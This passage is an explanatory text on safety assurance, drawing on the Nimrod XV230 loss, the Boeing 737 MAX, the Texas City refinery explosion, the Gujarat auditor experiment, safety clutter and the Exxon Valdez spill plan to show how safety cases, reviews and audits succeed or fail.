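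The first change added a cross-feed duct. According to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. The second change added a cooling system that drew hot air through the duct during normal flight. The third made air-to-air refuelling equipment permanent. An overfull tank could then expel fuel through a valve just ahead of the compartment containing the duct. The fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage, seep in through joints and touch pipes at about 400 degrees.

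Haddon-Cave thought this overflow was the most likely source of the fuel, followed by a leaking pipe coupling. If he was right, the aircraft caught fire even though the valve and the duct both worked as designed.

Fuel leaks on Nimrods had been a warning since the 1970s, and crews had seen the valve expel fuel during refuelling. A 1998 report on the fleet warned of the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on an old aircraft. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave said this should have been a "wake up call". By then, a safety case that should have dealt with the danger was nearly complete.

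### Who wrote and checked the case

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) managed the work and did the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost about £400,000.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning that it had not resolved them, and about 30 per cent "unclassified". Some were both, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct. For many open hazards, the company wrote only that somebody should do further work. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open, and gave the other two organisations the impression that it had finished.

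The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the case without adequate supervision. It signed off BAE Systems' reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and later approved the work without reading any of the reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team then worked through the outstanding hazards itself and wrongly classed H73 as tolerable.

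Haddon-Cave's explanation was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought that writing the safety case meant recording what they already knew.

A long service record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years without a fire of this kind. A statistician could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about three fires per 300,000 hours, or one every ten years. Even that limit assumes that the aircraft and its use stayed the same. The Nimrod had gained permanent refuelling equipment halfway through its life, had flown much more intensively since the late 1990s, and was getting old.

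### Where a reviewer could have caught the fault

The MOD set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), after the review. The MAA's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* lists specific errors in the Nimrod case. The last column of the table below adds a check that would probably have exposed each one.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the compartment | It had neither | Look inside the compartment |
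| The cross-feed duct is in use only while engines start | Crews used it routinely throughout flight | Ask a crew |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | Some parts had none, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition | Inspect several aircraft |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006 | Read the maintenance records |
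| No mention of fuel from the valve entering the compartment | Fuel had already run back and re-entered the fuselage | Read incident reports and ask crews who refuel in flight |
| H73 is open and unclassified | The danger was real | Read the list of hazards before signing |

A reviewer could have checked the leak rate with simple arithmetic. If the figure was per aircraft, 30 leaks a year would imply 30 million flying hours a year, or about 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously. If it was per coupling, the comparison is less absurd, but the reviewer would still have had good reason to ask for the leak records.

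The false claim about fire suppression probably did extra damage, because anyone who believed the compartment had its own extinguishing system had less reason to worry about how a fire might start there. The people best able to correct such claims had no part in the work. Few of the staff at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew the safety case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

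These checks look easy partly because we know where the fire started. A sensible reviewer in 2004 would have had many other hazards to consider, but would have ranked H73 near the top because it was potentially catastrophic and unresolved.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks, that somebody would then have dealt with them, and that XV230 would not have been lost. The errors in the table strongly support the first conclusion. Army Technology reports that Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, also told the inquest that there were mistakes in a hazard assessment that could have identified the fault. It is less certain that the MOD would have acted, because it was under heavy pressure to cut costs and the burst duct on XV227 had not been enough to reveal the danger. But a written statement that the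 fleet had an uncontrolled risk of catastrophic fire would have been much harder to set aside.

### "Paper safety" and risk cases

Haddon-Cave called the wider problem "paper safety". Outside consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, produced huge documents, partly to justify their invoices. These documents gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones and often described an old aircraft as its designers had drawn it decades earlier. Auditors checked whether the company had followed the process for writing a case, but seldom whether the case was right. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes his description of the result as a "paper 'vault'" in which people deposit risks and forget them.

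He wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 he called them invaluable when people use them properly. He proposed making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety. A risk case would be "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The regulator would own a single case for each type of aircraft, the military would write it instead of industry, and front-line crews and mechanics would have a major role.

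The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations in December 2009, according to slides by the Military Aviation Authority (2014). It rejected the new name, arguing that people already understood "safety case" and that a change would cause confusion, though it kept much of the substance. For each aircraft type, a senior officer called a duty holder became personally and legally responsible for the risk to life. The duty holder must sign a statement, based on the safety case, that the risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and flying stops if the statement is missing or withdrawn. But the duty holders own the cases, not the regulator, and industry still supplies the initial design case.

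It is harder to tell whether the cases improved. In 2012 outside auditors reviewed each recommendation. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* lists the requirement for a single, concise case as completed because it was now in the regulations. The auditors had not examined in detail whether anyone had slimmed the cases down. In 2014 a second panel was satisfied that the MOD had implemented the recommendations as intended (MAA External Audit Panel, 2017). Yet the manual, which draws on research the regulator commissioned in 2016, reports that the regulator's own audits had found that people still poorly understood how to develop and use a safety case. Too often, the case was just a store of evidence with no argument connecting it.

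The MOD changed the rules and responsibilities fairly quickly, but the quality of the documents lagged behind. In 2012 the auditors counted a recommendation as complete once there was a regulation, which was a mild version of what Haddon-Cave had complained about. The duty holder's signature is probably the more important reform. It gives one named person a strong reason to read the case, although QinetiQ's approval shows that people can sign documents they haven't read.

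### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Nimrod's safety case was wrong from the beginning. An assessment can also start out reasonable and become wrong when the design changes, which is roughly what happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It needed two signals to activate, one for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air and one for the g-force. In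 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and removed the g-force condition. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. It could also activate again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. America's National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated a faulty angle sensor, which also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude. In terms of layer of protection analysis, the pilots were not an independent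 layer against a faulty sensor, because the same fault set off alarms that slowed their response.

Indonesian investigators concluded that the wrong assumption about pilots, and an incomplete review of those alarms, led Boeing to consider a single sensor good enough. On the flight that crashed off Indonesia, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

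People inside Boeing had raised the right doubts. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer emailed to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Both were defeaters, but neither led the company to change the design before the crashes.

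The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. A panel of international aviation authorities found in 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed, and had not evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it gave the FAA. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA test pilots knew of the 2016 change but key certification engineers did not. Because the information was divided this way, no one outside Boeing was well placed to ask how a single faulty sensor could affect the new version.

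The first crash should have reopened the question completely. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had already told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later. The version of MCAS that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares readings from both sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high.

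### How to review a safety case

The reviewer should not have written any of the case or depend for pay or promotion on the manager who wants it approved. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, though formally independent, never clarified its role. The contract should therefore state what the reviewer has to check, guarantee access to all the documents and to the people who use the system, and allow the reviewer to refuse to sign. The reviewer should list what they have read and report directly to whoever decides whether to operate the system.

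Before opening the case, the reviewer can list the ways they think the system might kill someone, then compare the list with the author's. Reading the case first would make it harder to think of anything the author had left out. The reviewer then takes each important claim, asks what they would expect to see if it were false, and looks for it. For MCAS, this would have meant simulating a false sensor reading and all the alarms it sets off. Hawkins recommends that authors also look for such challenges after writing each level of the argument, and that independent reviews take place at several points during development, while the design can still change.

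Some claims are about physical equipment, which the reviewer has to inspect in person, preferably with the people who maintain it. Checking a random sample of claims is useful if errors are common. If 10 per cent of the claims are false, checking 20 of them has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. If only 2 per cent are false, the chance is 33 per cent. A reviewer should therefore check every claim that protection against a catastrophe depends on, and sample the others. Finding even one false claim in the sample is a reason to check many more.

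Every unresolved hazard needs an owner, a deadline and a description of the evidence that would resolve it. The reviewer counts the hazards still open, starting with the most serious, and puts the number on the first page of the review. If the company wants to operate with a potentially fatal hazard open, whoever decides this should accept it under their own name. The reviewer also has to examine recently closed hazards. H73 went from open to tolerable without a sound reason, which would have lowered the count of open hazards and looked like progress.

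The company should decide in advance which events will reopen the case. These include any change in what the system can do, how people use it or how long it will stay in service, and any accident or near miss that the case implied was very unlikely. A numerical threshold makes the rule harder to evade. The depot's safety case in the previous section assumed that the tank's gauge fails no more than 0.1 times a year. At that rate, the chance of two or more failures in one year is only about 0.5 per cent, so a second failure within a year should reopen the case. At Buncefield, such a rule would have applied long before the explosion. Somebody outside the design team should judge whether a change matters, because the designers may regard it as minor, as Boeing did with the low-speed version of MCAS.

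### What review costs and what it misses

A serious review takes skilled people away from other work and can delay a project. In 2014, the MAA had about 250 staff to regulate 1,876 aircraft of 76 types. In 2012, auditors noted that it had never been fully staffed and that its first set of regulations had created a surge of work for duty holders.

The benefit can still be large compared with the cost. HSE's guidance valued preventing one death at £1.65 million, so preventing the 14 deaths on XV230 would have been worth about £23 million, not counting the aircraft. A proper review costing another £400,000, as much as the whole safety case, would have been worth the money if it had reduced the chance of such an accident by about 1.7 percentage points.

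Even good reviewers miss things, as the two in Greenwell and colleagues' study did. A company can use the overlap between two reviewers' lists to estimate how many mistakes remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 mistakes, a second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's mistakes. If that is also their success rate for mistakes in general, the case contains

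12 × 10 / 6 = 20 mistakes

Together, the reviewers have found 16 different mistakes, so about 4 remain. The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all mistakes are equally easy to find. If some are harder to find, both reviewers will tend to miss the same ones, and more than 4 will remain.

Reviewers also depend on what the company tells them. BAE Systems concealed how much work it had left undone, and key FAA engineers did not know that MCAS had changed. If authors see the reviewer as an enemy, they may volunteer even less. A reviewer whose success depends on the number of objections may fill a report with trivial ones, and the author spends weeks answering them while a serious fault gets no more attention than the rest. It helps to rank objections by the harm that could result and settle the worst first.

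The Nimrod and the 737 MAX are also a biased sample. Investigators studied them because the reviews failed and people died. When a review catches a fatal fault, there is no accident to investigate. The two cases show how a review can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often reviews succeed. A company could estimate this by planting known errors in a copy of a safety case and counting how many its reviewers catch.

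## Audit the safeguards in use

A safety case describes a system as it was when reviewers approved it. Later, valves seize, crews leave switches disabled and managers postpone repairs. An audit checks whether the safeguards exist, work and have the effect claimed in the safety case.

### Four questions about one valve

The depot's automatic trip closes a shutdown valve when the petrol tank gets too full. An auditor can ask four questions about that valve, and each needs different evidence.

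| Question | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | The valve appears on the current drawing, and the auditor finds it on the pipe | It may close too slowly |
| Is it designed for the hazard? | A calculation shows that it stops the fastest delivery before the tank overflows | It may have seized |
| Does it operate? | The auditor watches a test, from the sensor to the closed valve | The crew may disable it between tests, or the tank may need it far more often than expected |
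| Does it reduce the risk? | A log shows every time the tank reached the trip level, what the valve did, and when the trip was off | There may be too few events to measure a small failure rate |

The design calculation depends on how the depot uses the tank. Suppose the trip acts when the tank has room for 20 more cubic metres, and the sensor and valve together take 90 seconds to stop the flow. At 600 cubic metres an hour, the limit in the depot's safety case, at most 15 cubic metres enter in that time. At 900, the rate one pipeline reached at Buncefield, up to 22.5 enter, and the tank can overflow even if the valve is in perfect condition.

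The auditor should choose the day of the test and watch the first attempt. A crew that greases the valve beforehand, or records only a second attempt, learns nothing about how the valve would have behaved in an emergency. Even when the tests are honest, ten annual tests without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the valve fails less than about 26 per cent of the time. Showing directly that it fails no more than 1 time in 100 would take about 300 tests without a failure, so the depot has to combine its own records with those for identical valves elsewhere.

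The log can reveal a problem that no test would find. According to the safety case, the gauge fails once in 10 years and the alarm then fails 1 time in 10, so the tank should need the trip about once a century. Suppose the log shows that the trip closed the valve three times in five years. The tank then needed the trip 60 times as often as the case assumed, which puts the risk of a fatal fire at about 300 in a million a year instead of 5, though a manager might count three successes. Perhaps the gauge is unreliable, or operators have started to use the trip as the normal way to end a delivery.

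### Why many audits stop at the documents

An auditor can check fifty valves against a drawing in an afternoon, but watching one test may mean stopping a delivery and paying a crew. Judging a design calculation takes an engineer who knows the equipment. Documents look much the same at every site, so a company can score them and compare the results. Managers can also dispute an opinion about risk more easily than a finding that a form is missing.

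A completed assessment form may contain very little information about the danger. In 2004, staff at BP's refinery in Texas City had to assess the danger of putting an office trailer near two process units, but none of them knew how to use the company's method. They attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and noted its distance from a warehouse. An auditor who checked only whether the file contained an assessment could have recorded the requirement as met.

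### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Liquid shot out of a vent stack and its vapour exploded, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*. The explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, many of them in or around trailers near the stack.

The board's full report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), shows that the operators could know little about the level in the tower. On paper they had three ways to detect overfilling, but poor maintenance had probably disabled them all. The level transmitter indicated that the tower was less than full and the level was falling, probably because nobody had calibrated it for the liquid inside. A separate high-level alarm had worn parts and did not sound. The sight glass, a window for checking the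 level by eye, was too dirty to see through.

Each of the four audit questions would have exposed a problem at the refinery. The high-level alarm on the drum below the vent stack appeared on the list of critical alarms as "Cooling Tower Sump Low Level". The refinery had known for about ten years that many relief valves had no calculation to show that they were big enough. Technicians usually tested the drum's alarm by pushing its float with a rod, which hid that the float was damaged and probably could not respond to rising liquid. The faulty alarm did not cause the release, though the U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought a working one might have given some people time to leave.

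The strongest warning was in the tower's operating history. In the previous five years, the level had gone above the transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look at the computer records, where an auditor could have found it without touching the equipment.

A safety review had concluded that overfilling was not credible because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. But nobody had designated either device as safety-critical, and investigators found no record of any work on the transmitter in the five years before the explosion. An auditor who checks the maintenance history of every device the safety case depends on should catch this kind of gap.

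### Findings that nobody acted on

BP had audited the refinery often. In 2001 and again in 2004, people from other BP sites with experience in process safety (preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases) spent a week auditing it. They looked mainly at management systems and did little to verify what workers did. They could not check every topic in every unit, and neither audit's findings mentioned the unit that later exploded.

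Still, the auditors found much of what was wrong. In 2001 they reported that operating procedures were out of date and that staff had changed equipment without the required safety review. They also found that 9 per cent of the recommendations from hazard studies were still open, including some from 1993. In 2004 they reported the missing relief valve calculations, and 20 per cent of open actions were overdue. A wider company audit in 2003 found the refinery's equipment in poor condition. The site's leader was disappointed because "many things have shown up before".

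The refinery aimed to close 90 per cent of its process safety actions. The closure rate fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, and the process safety manager said it had been falling since the company stopped counting it towards bonuses in 2003. For actions from accident investigations, the rate was 33 per cent at the end of 2004.

Paying people to close actions is risky too, because they may close them without fixing anything. The refinery's computer system let maintenance staff close a job even if nobody had done the work. It is better to keep an action open until someone other than its owner has seen the repair. The auditor can then check a few closed actions on site, starting with those that protect against the worst accidents. The company should also report the age of its oldest dangerous fault, because a high closure rate can easily hide such a fault.

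The findings also became weaker as staff combined the refineries' yearly reports into summaries for senior executives. In one summary for 2004, they claimed "real advancements" in safety and did not mention that three people had died at Texas City that year. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the safety board, said that BP's executives and directors "either did not get, or failed to respond to" process safety audits, as Claims Journal (2007) reported. The refinery's manager said that early in 2005 senior executives had "high praise" for the site's auditing.

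More thorough audits might have found the damaged float, but they would not have been enough by themselves. Managers knew before the start-up that the transmitter, the sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, and they started the unit anyway. An audit needs someone who can stop the work when it finds such faults.

### Injury rates and the risk of explosion

BP's executives thought safety at the refinery was improving because fewer people were getting hurt. In July 2004 managers told a visiting executive that the site's injury rate was its "best ever", even though there had been a $30 million fire in March and a fatal fall in May. The rate excluded deaths, following a definition set by OSHA, America's workplace safety regulator. It was also the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004. It counted for 10 per cent of the bonus, while controlling costs counted for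 50 per cent.

The company's vice president for refinery safety later said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. Eight days before the explosion, the site's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

The safety board had recommended that BP set up an independent panel. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired it, and Nancy Leveson was a member. In a passage that Izundu quotes, the panel concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) also warned that a long period without a process accident can make people complacent.

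OSHA had a similar blind spot. It focused its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, and the safety board found that this drew attention away from rarer disasters, according to CBS News.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator measures whether people are doing the work that keeps a safeguard effective, such as the share of the petrol tank's trip tests that the crew completed on time. A lagging indicator measures events that show a safeguard has already failed or come under strain, such as the number of times the level went above the alarm or the number of times the trip had to act. The depot needs both kinds because the crew could complete every test on time while a problem the tests don't address keeps causing the trip to act.

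Leading and lagging indicators both have to measure the hazard in question. In 2004, Texas City staff recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked. These were a leading indicator, but the programme did not typically cover process safety. The injury rate was a lagging indicator of other kinds of accident.

The refinery had a useful lagging indicator. The number of times that equipment leaked or released its contents rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase of 52 per cent. If the releases were independent, chance alone would almost never produce such a jump. Better reporting could explain some of it, and the count does not distinguish a drip from a large escape of gas. But managers could have seen the change within two years, and they could not have learned as much from the refinery's 23 deaths in 30 years. BP tracked the releases but, according to the safety board, did not manage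 them.

An indicator should lead to a decision. For example, the depot could agree in advance to stop deliveries to the tank if a trip test is more than a month late or the trip acts twice in a year. Without such a rule, a bad figure can remain on a chart for years, as the overdue actions did at Texas City.

### Power's *The Audit Society*

The accounting scholar Michael Power gave a wider explanation of why audits can become common even when they don't show whether anything works. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors cannot examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its internal controls. The organisation then has to produce records of those controls, and it may start to prefer work that is easy to record.

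Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. In some organisations, staff keep records only for the auditor, and the records have little to do with the real work. In others, the records change the work, so people spend their time on whatever the auditor can count. Either way, the audit reassures people. When an audited organisation fails badly, people usually blame that particular audit and ask for more auditing, so auditing itself is hard to discredit.

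Power was interpreting how institutions behave and did not measure how often audits fail. His account fits Texas City only in part. Executives did take comfort from the existence of the audits, and the auditors did look mainly at systems. But the auditors also recorded serious and embarrassing faults that should have worried anyone who read their reports closely.

Ben Hutchinson has studied safety audits more directly, including in *Audit masquerade*, a paper he wrote with Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae. According to Bateman's summary, Hutchinson's research found that audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that precede a disaster, and did more to give comfort than to help companies find and fix serious problems.

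A company can check for this by sorting the corrective actions from its past audits into those that changed equipment or the way people work and those that changed only a document. Changing a document is sometimes the right remedy, for instance when operators are following an outdated start-up procedure. But if nearly every action changed only a document, either the plant is in very good condition or the auditors are not inspecting it.

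### The Gujarat experiment

BP's auditors worked for BP. Many industries use outside auditors, but the company being audited chooses and pays them, so they may lose the next contract if they report bad news. An AI developer that hires its own outside assessors creates the same conflict of interest.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit arrangement for some factories and not others. Under the existing rules, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution in three seasons of the year. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could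 lose their licence for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

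- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

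Towards the end, the colleges also checked some factories under the old system. Auditors at these factories reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 56 per cent were, so about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance. For smoke particles, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose ones that were legal but not low enough to look suspicious.

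Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they also reported more violations at the factories with the new rules. The same firms behaved differently when their income did not depend on pleasing the factory, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

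About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This result is less secure than the one on reporting because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. If the highest readings are capped, the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution.

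The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions in pollution, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. Accurate audits gave factories a reason to clean up because they knew the regulator acted on bad results.

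The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own.

### How far the result applies to rare disasters

The conflict of interest also arises outside pollution auditing, and the finding about honest reporting probably applies to any safeguard that a second person can test. A regulator could assign auditors to petrol depots at random, pay them from a fund that all the depots pay into, and send a second team to test a fifth of the valves. If a repeat test always exposed a false report, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have an 11 per cent chance of escaping detection. The second team would have to arrive soon after the first and without warning, because a depot can free a stuck valve in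 an hour. The regulator would also have to limit random assignment to auditors who understand the equipment.

It is much harder to show that better audits would prevent disasters. Researchers can measure pollution on any working day, but a depot that will explode in three years may look exactly like one that won't. Disasters are also too rare to count, which is a problem in testing safety cases too. If each of 473 plants had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, there would be a 91 per cent chance of no disasters during a two-year experiment. Researchers could measure whether valves closed when tested, but they would need an argument like the one in a safety case to connect those results with fewer deaths.

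Gujarat's auditors mostly failed to report something they could easily have measured. BP's auditors reported many problems but missed others because of where they looked. Changing who paid them would not have made them test the drum's float with liquid or made BP repair the transmitter. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The experiment is a good reason to change how refineries hire and pay auditors, but the auditors also need instructions to test the equipment and a regulator willing to act on what they find.

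## Check whether the procedures reduce harm

The petrol depot now has a hazard study, a risk calculation, a safety case, reviews and audits. These all take time that people could have spent repairing valves. Managers need to know which of them make a fire less likely, and they can't find out by counting documents.

### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish two things that are often both called "safety". Safety work is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments, induction talks and safety meetings. The safety of work is the prevention of injury while people do their jobs. A depot that gives a new tanker driver an induction talk has done safety work, but the driver is safer only if the talk changes what he does at the tank.

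In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk for Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) trace the steps between a driver's induction and a safer job. The induction has to change what the driver knows, that knowledge has to change what he does, and the new behaviour has to make the job safer. If each step succeeded half the time, the induction would make one driver in eight safer.

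Rae and Provan's model has four kinds of safety work. Social safety work affirms that people value safety, as when a manager opens a meeting with a story about an accident. Demonstrated safety work proves safety to outsiders, for example by preparing a file for an inspector. Administrative safety work sets up rules and keeps to them, such as by updating the depot's list of procedures. Physical safety work changes the workplace itself, such as by fitting the interlock on the tank's inlet valve. Rae and Provan treat safety work as different from safety, and their whole argument depends on that difference. A critic who lists the four kinds in a blog post, *Smoke Screen Safety*, overlooks this in objecting that safety is none of these things and consists of helping people tackle risk.

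For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 safety professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher observed more than 240 hours of their work. The professionals mostly did administrative work, social work and work to demonstrate safety. The researchers found no work directed at reducing the risks to workers, and the professionals often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with what line managers wanted, the managers' objectives came first.

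The study had a small sample of twelve people, and two of the researchers had devised the categories they were applying. It also doesn't show how much physical safety work other people in the same companies did, and engineers and maintenance crews may do most of it. So the study is decent evidence of how one profession spends its day, but weak evidence of how safe the workers were.

Rae and Provan think safety work persists because it is so hard to measure how safe the work itself is. A depot with no injuries this year may be safe or lucky, and it can't easily show an inspector which. It can show a completed training register, so the register comes to substitute for evidence that the depot is safe. They add that even safety work that prevents no injuries may be necessary, because a company that could not convince outsiders it was doing enough would have to stop operating. Some safety work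 plainly does protect people, they say, but nobody can easily tell which part.

### Why procedures accumulate

Safety clutter is safety work that doesn't make operations safer. For *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in Australian construction, including contractors, clients, regulators and union officials. The interviewees easily found examples. One firm could track its vehicles by satellite in real time but still made drivers fill in a journey form. Another kept rewriting its safety system because four or five outside auditors in a year each had a different view of what it should contain.

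In the best example, builders have to write a method statement describing how they will do high-risk work safely. These statements had grown to 60 or even 90 pages, and everyone knew that workers didn't read them. Companies responded by keeping the long statement and adding a short card, covering the same hazards, for workers to fill in before each task.

Procedures pile up like this because adding one is easier than removing one. After an accident, managers are under pressure to act, and a new form is quick and visible. They face no comparable pressure to remove a form, and whoever does remove one risks being blamed if an accident follows, while nobody gets into trouble for keeping it. A company that adds five procedures a year and drops one will have 40 more after a decade, even if each looked sensible at the time.

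Even short forms can take up a lot of working time. If 200 workers each spend ten minutes a day on a form for 220 days a year, they spend about 7,300 hours on it, roughly the working time of four people. Four extra maintenance technicians would probably do more for a refinery's safety than most forms.

For *Safety clutter*, published in June 2026, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues held three focus groups and visited 11 American building sites to sort clutter into types. Their most useful distinction is between effort that could never help and effort that would help if it were better designed or delivered. A 90-page method statement is the second kind, and cutting it to two pages makes more sense than abolishing it. They acknowledge that more evidence is needed to show that clutter causes serious injuries or deaths.

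There is also little evidence on the effect of removing safety clutter. The Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity through safety decluttering* reports that a project on routine water-pipe renewal found that safety documents had little to do with keeping crews safe, and that removing clutter improved productivity, workmanship and how teams talked about safety. These results are encouraging, but they come from one programme of repetitive work, and better conversations about safety do not necessarily mean fewer injuries. Lim and colleagues warn that a company that removes procedures without understanding them may remove some that protect people.

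### A plan for an oil spill

Some plans describe a response that could not work. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls them "fantasy documents" and argues that companies and governments write them for disasters they can't control, and that the plans serve as symbols of order. One of his examples is the plan for an oil spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska.

Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, which ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil companies, was responsible for the immediate response. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) compares Alyeska's plan with what happened, drawing on ten days Clarke spent in Alaska that July. The plan had 248 pages, perhaps two-thirds of them maps and lists of equipment. The scenario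 for a large spill took up about two pages, and Alyeska included it only because state regulators insisted.

| | Alyeska's scenario for a large spill | The Exxon Valdez |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
| Floating barriers around the ship | Within 5 hours | About 35 hours after the grounding |
| Wind | 5 knots | Calm at first, 70 miles an hour by the third day |
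| Chemicals to disperse the oil | On site, probably within 9 to 17 hours | 4,000 gallons on hand, when the response needed nearly 500,000 |
| Communication and coordination | Flawless | Confusion over who was in charge |

The barge that carried the barriers was due for replacement, and the crew had unloaded it. Reloading it took ten hours. Alyeska had expected to recover 65 per cent of the oil from a spill nearly as large as this one, and to leave only 5 per cent in the environment.

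The scenario described the size of the accident fairly well, but its assumptions about the response were far too hopeful. The warehouse held less than 1 per cent of the dispersant that a spill like this one required. A regulator could have discovered this by asking, but the Alaskan environment department approved the plan without finding out. This is why Clarke thinks the oil companies' greed is an inadequate explanation. Every organisation with a say had become complacent after 12 years without a catastrophe.

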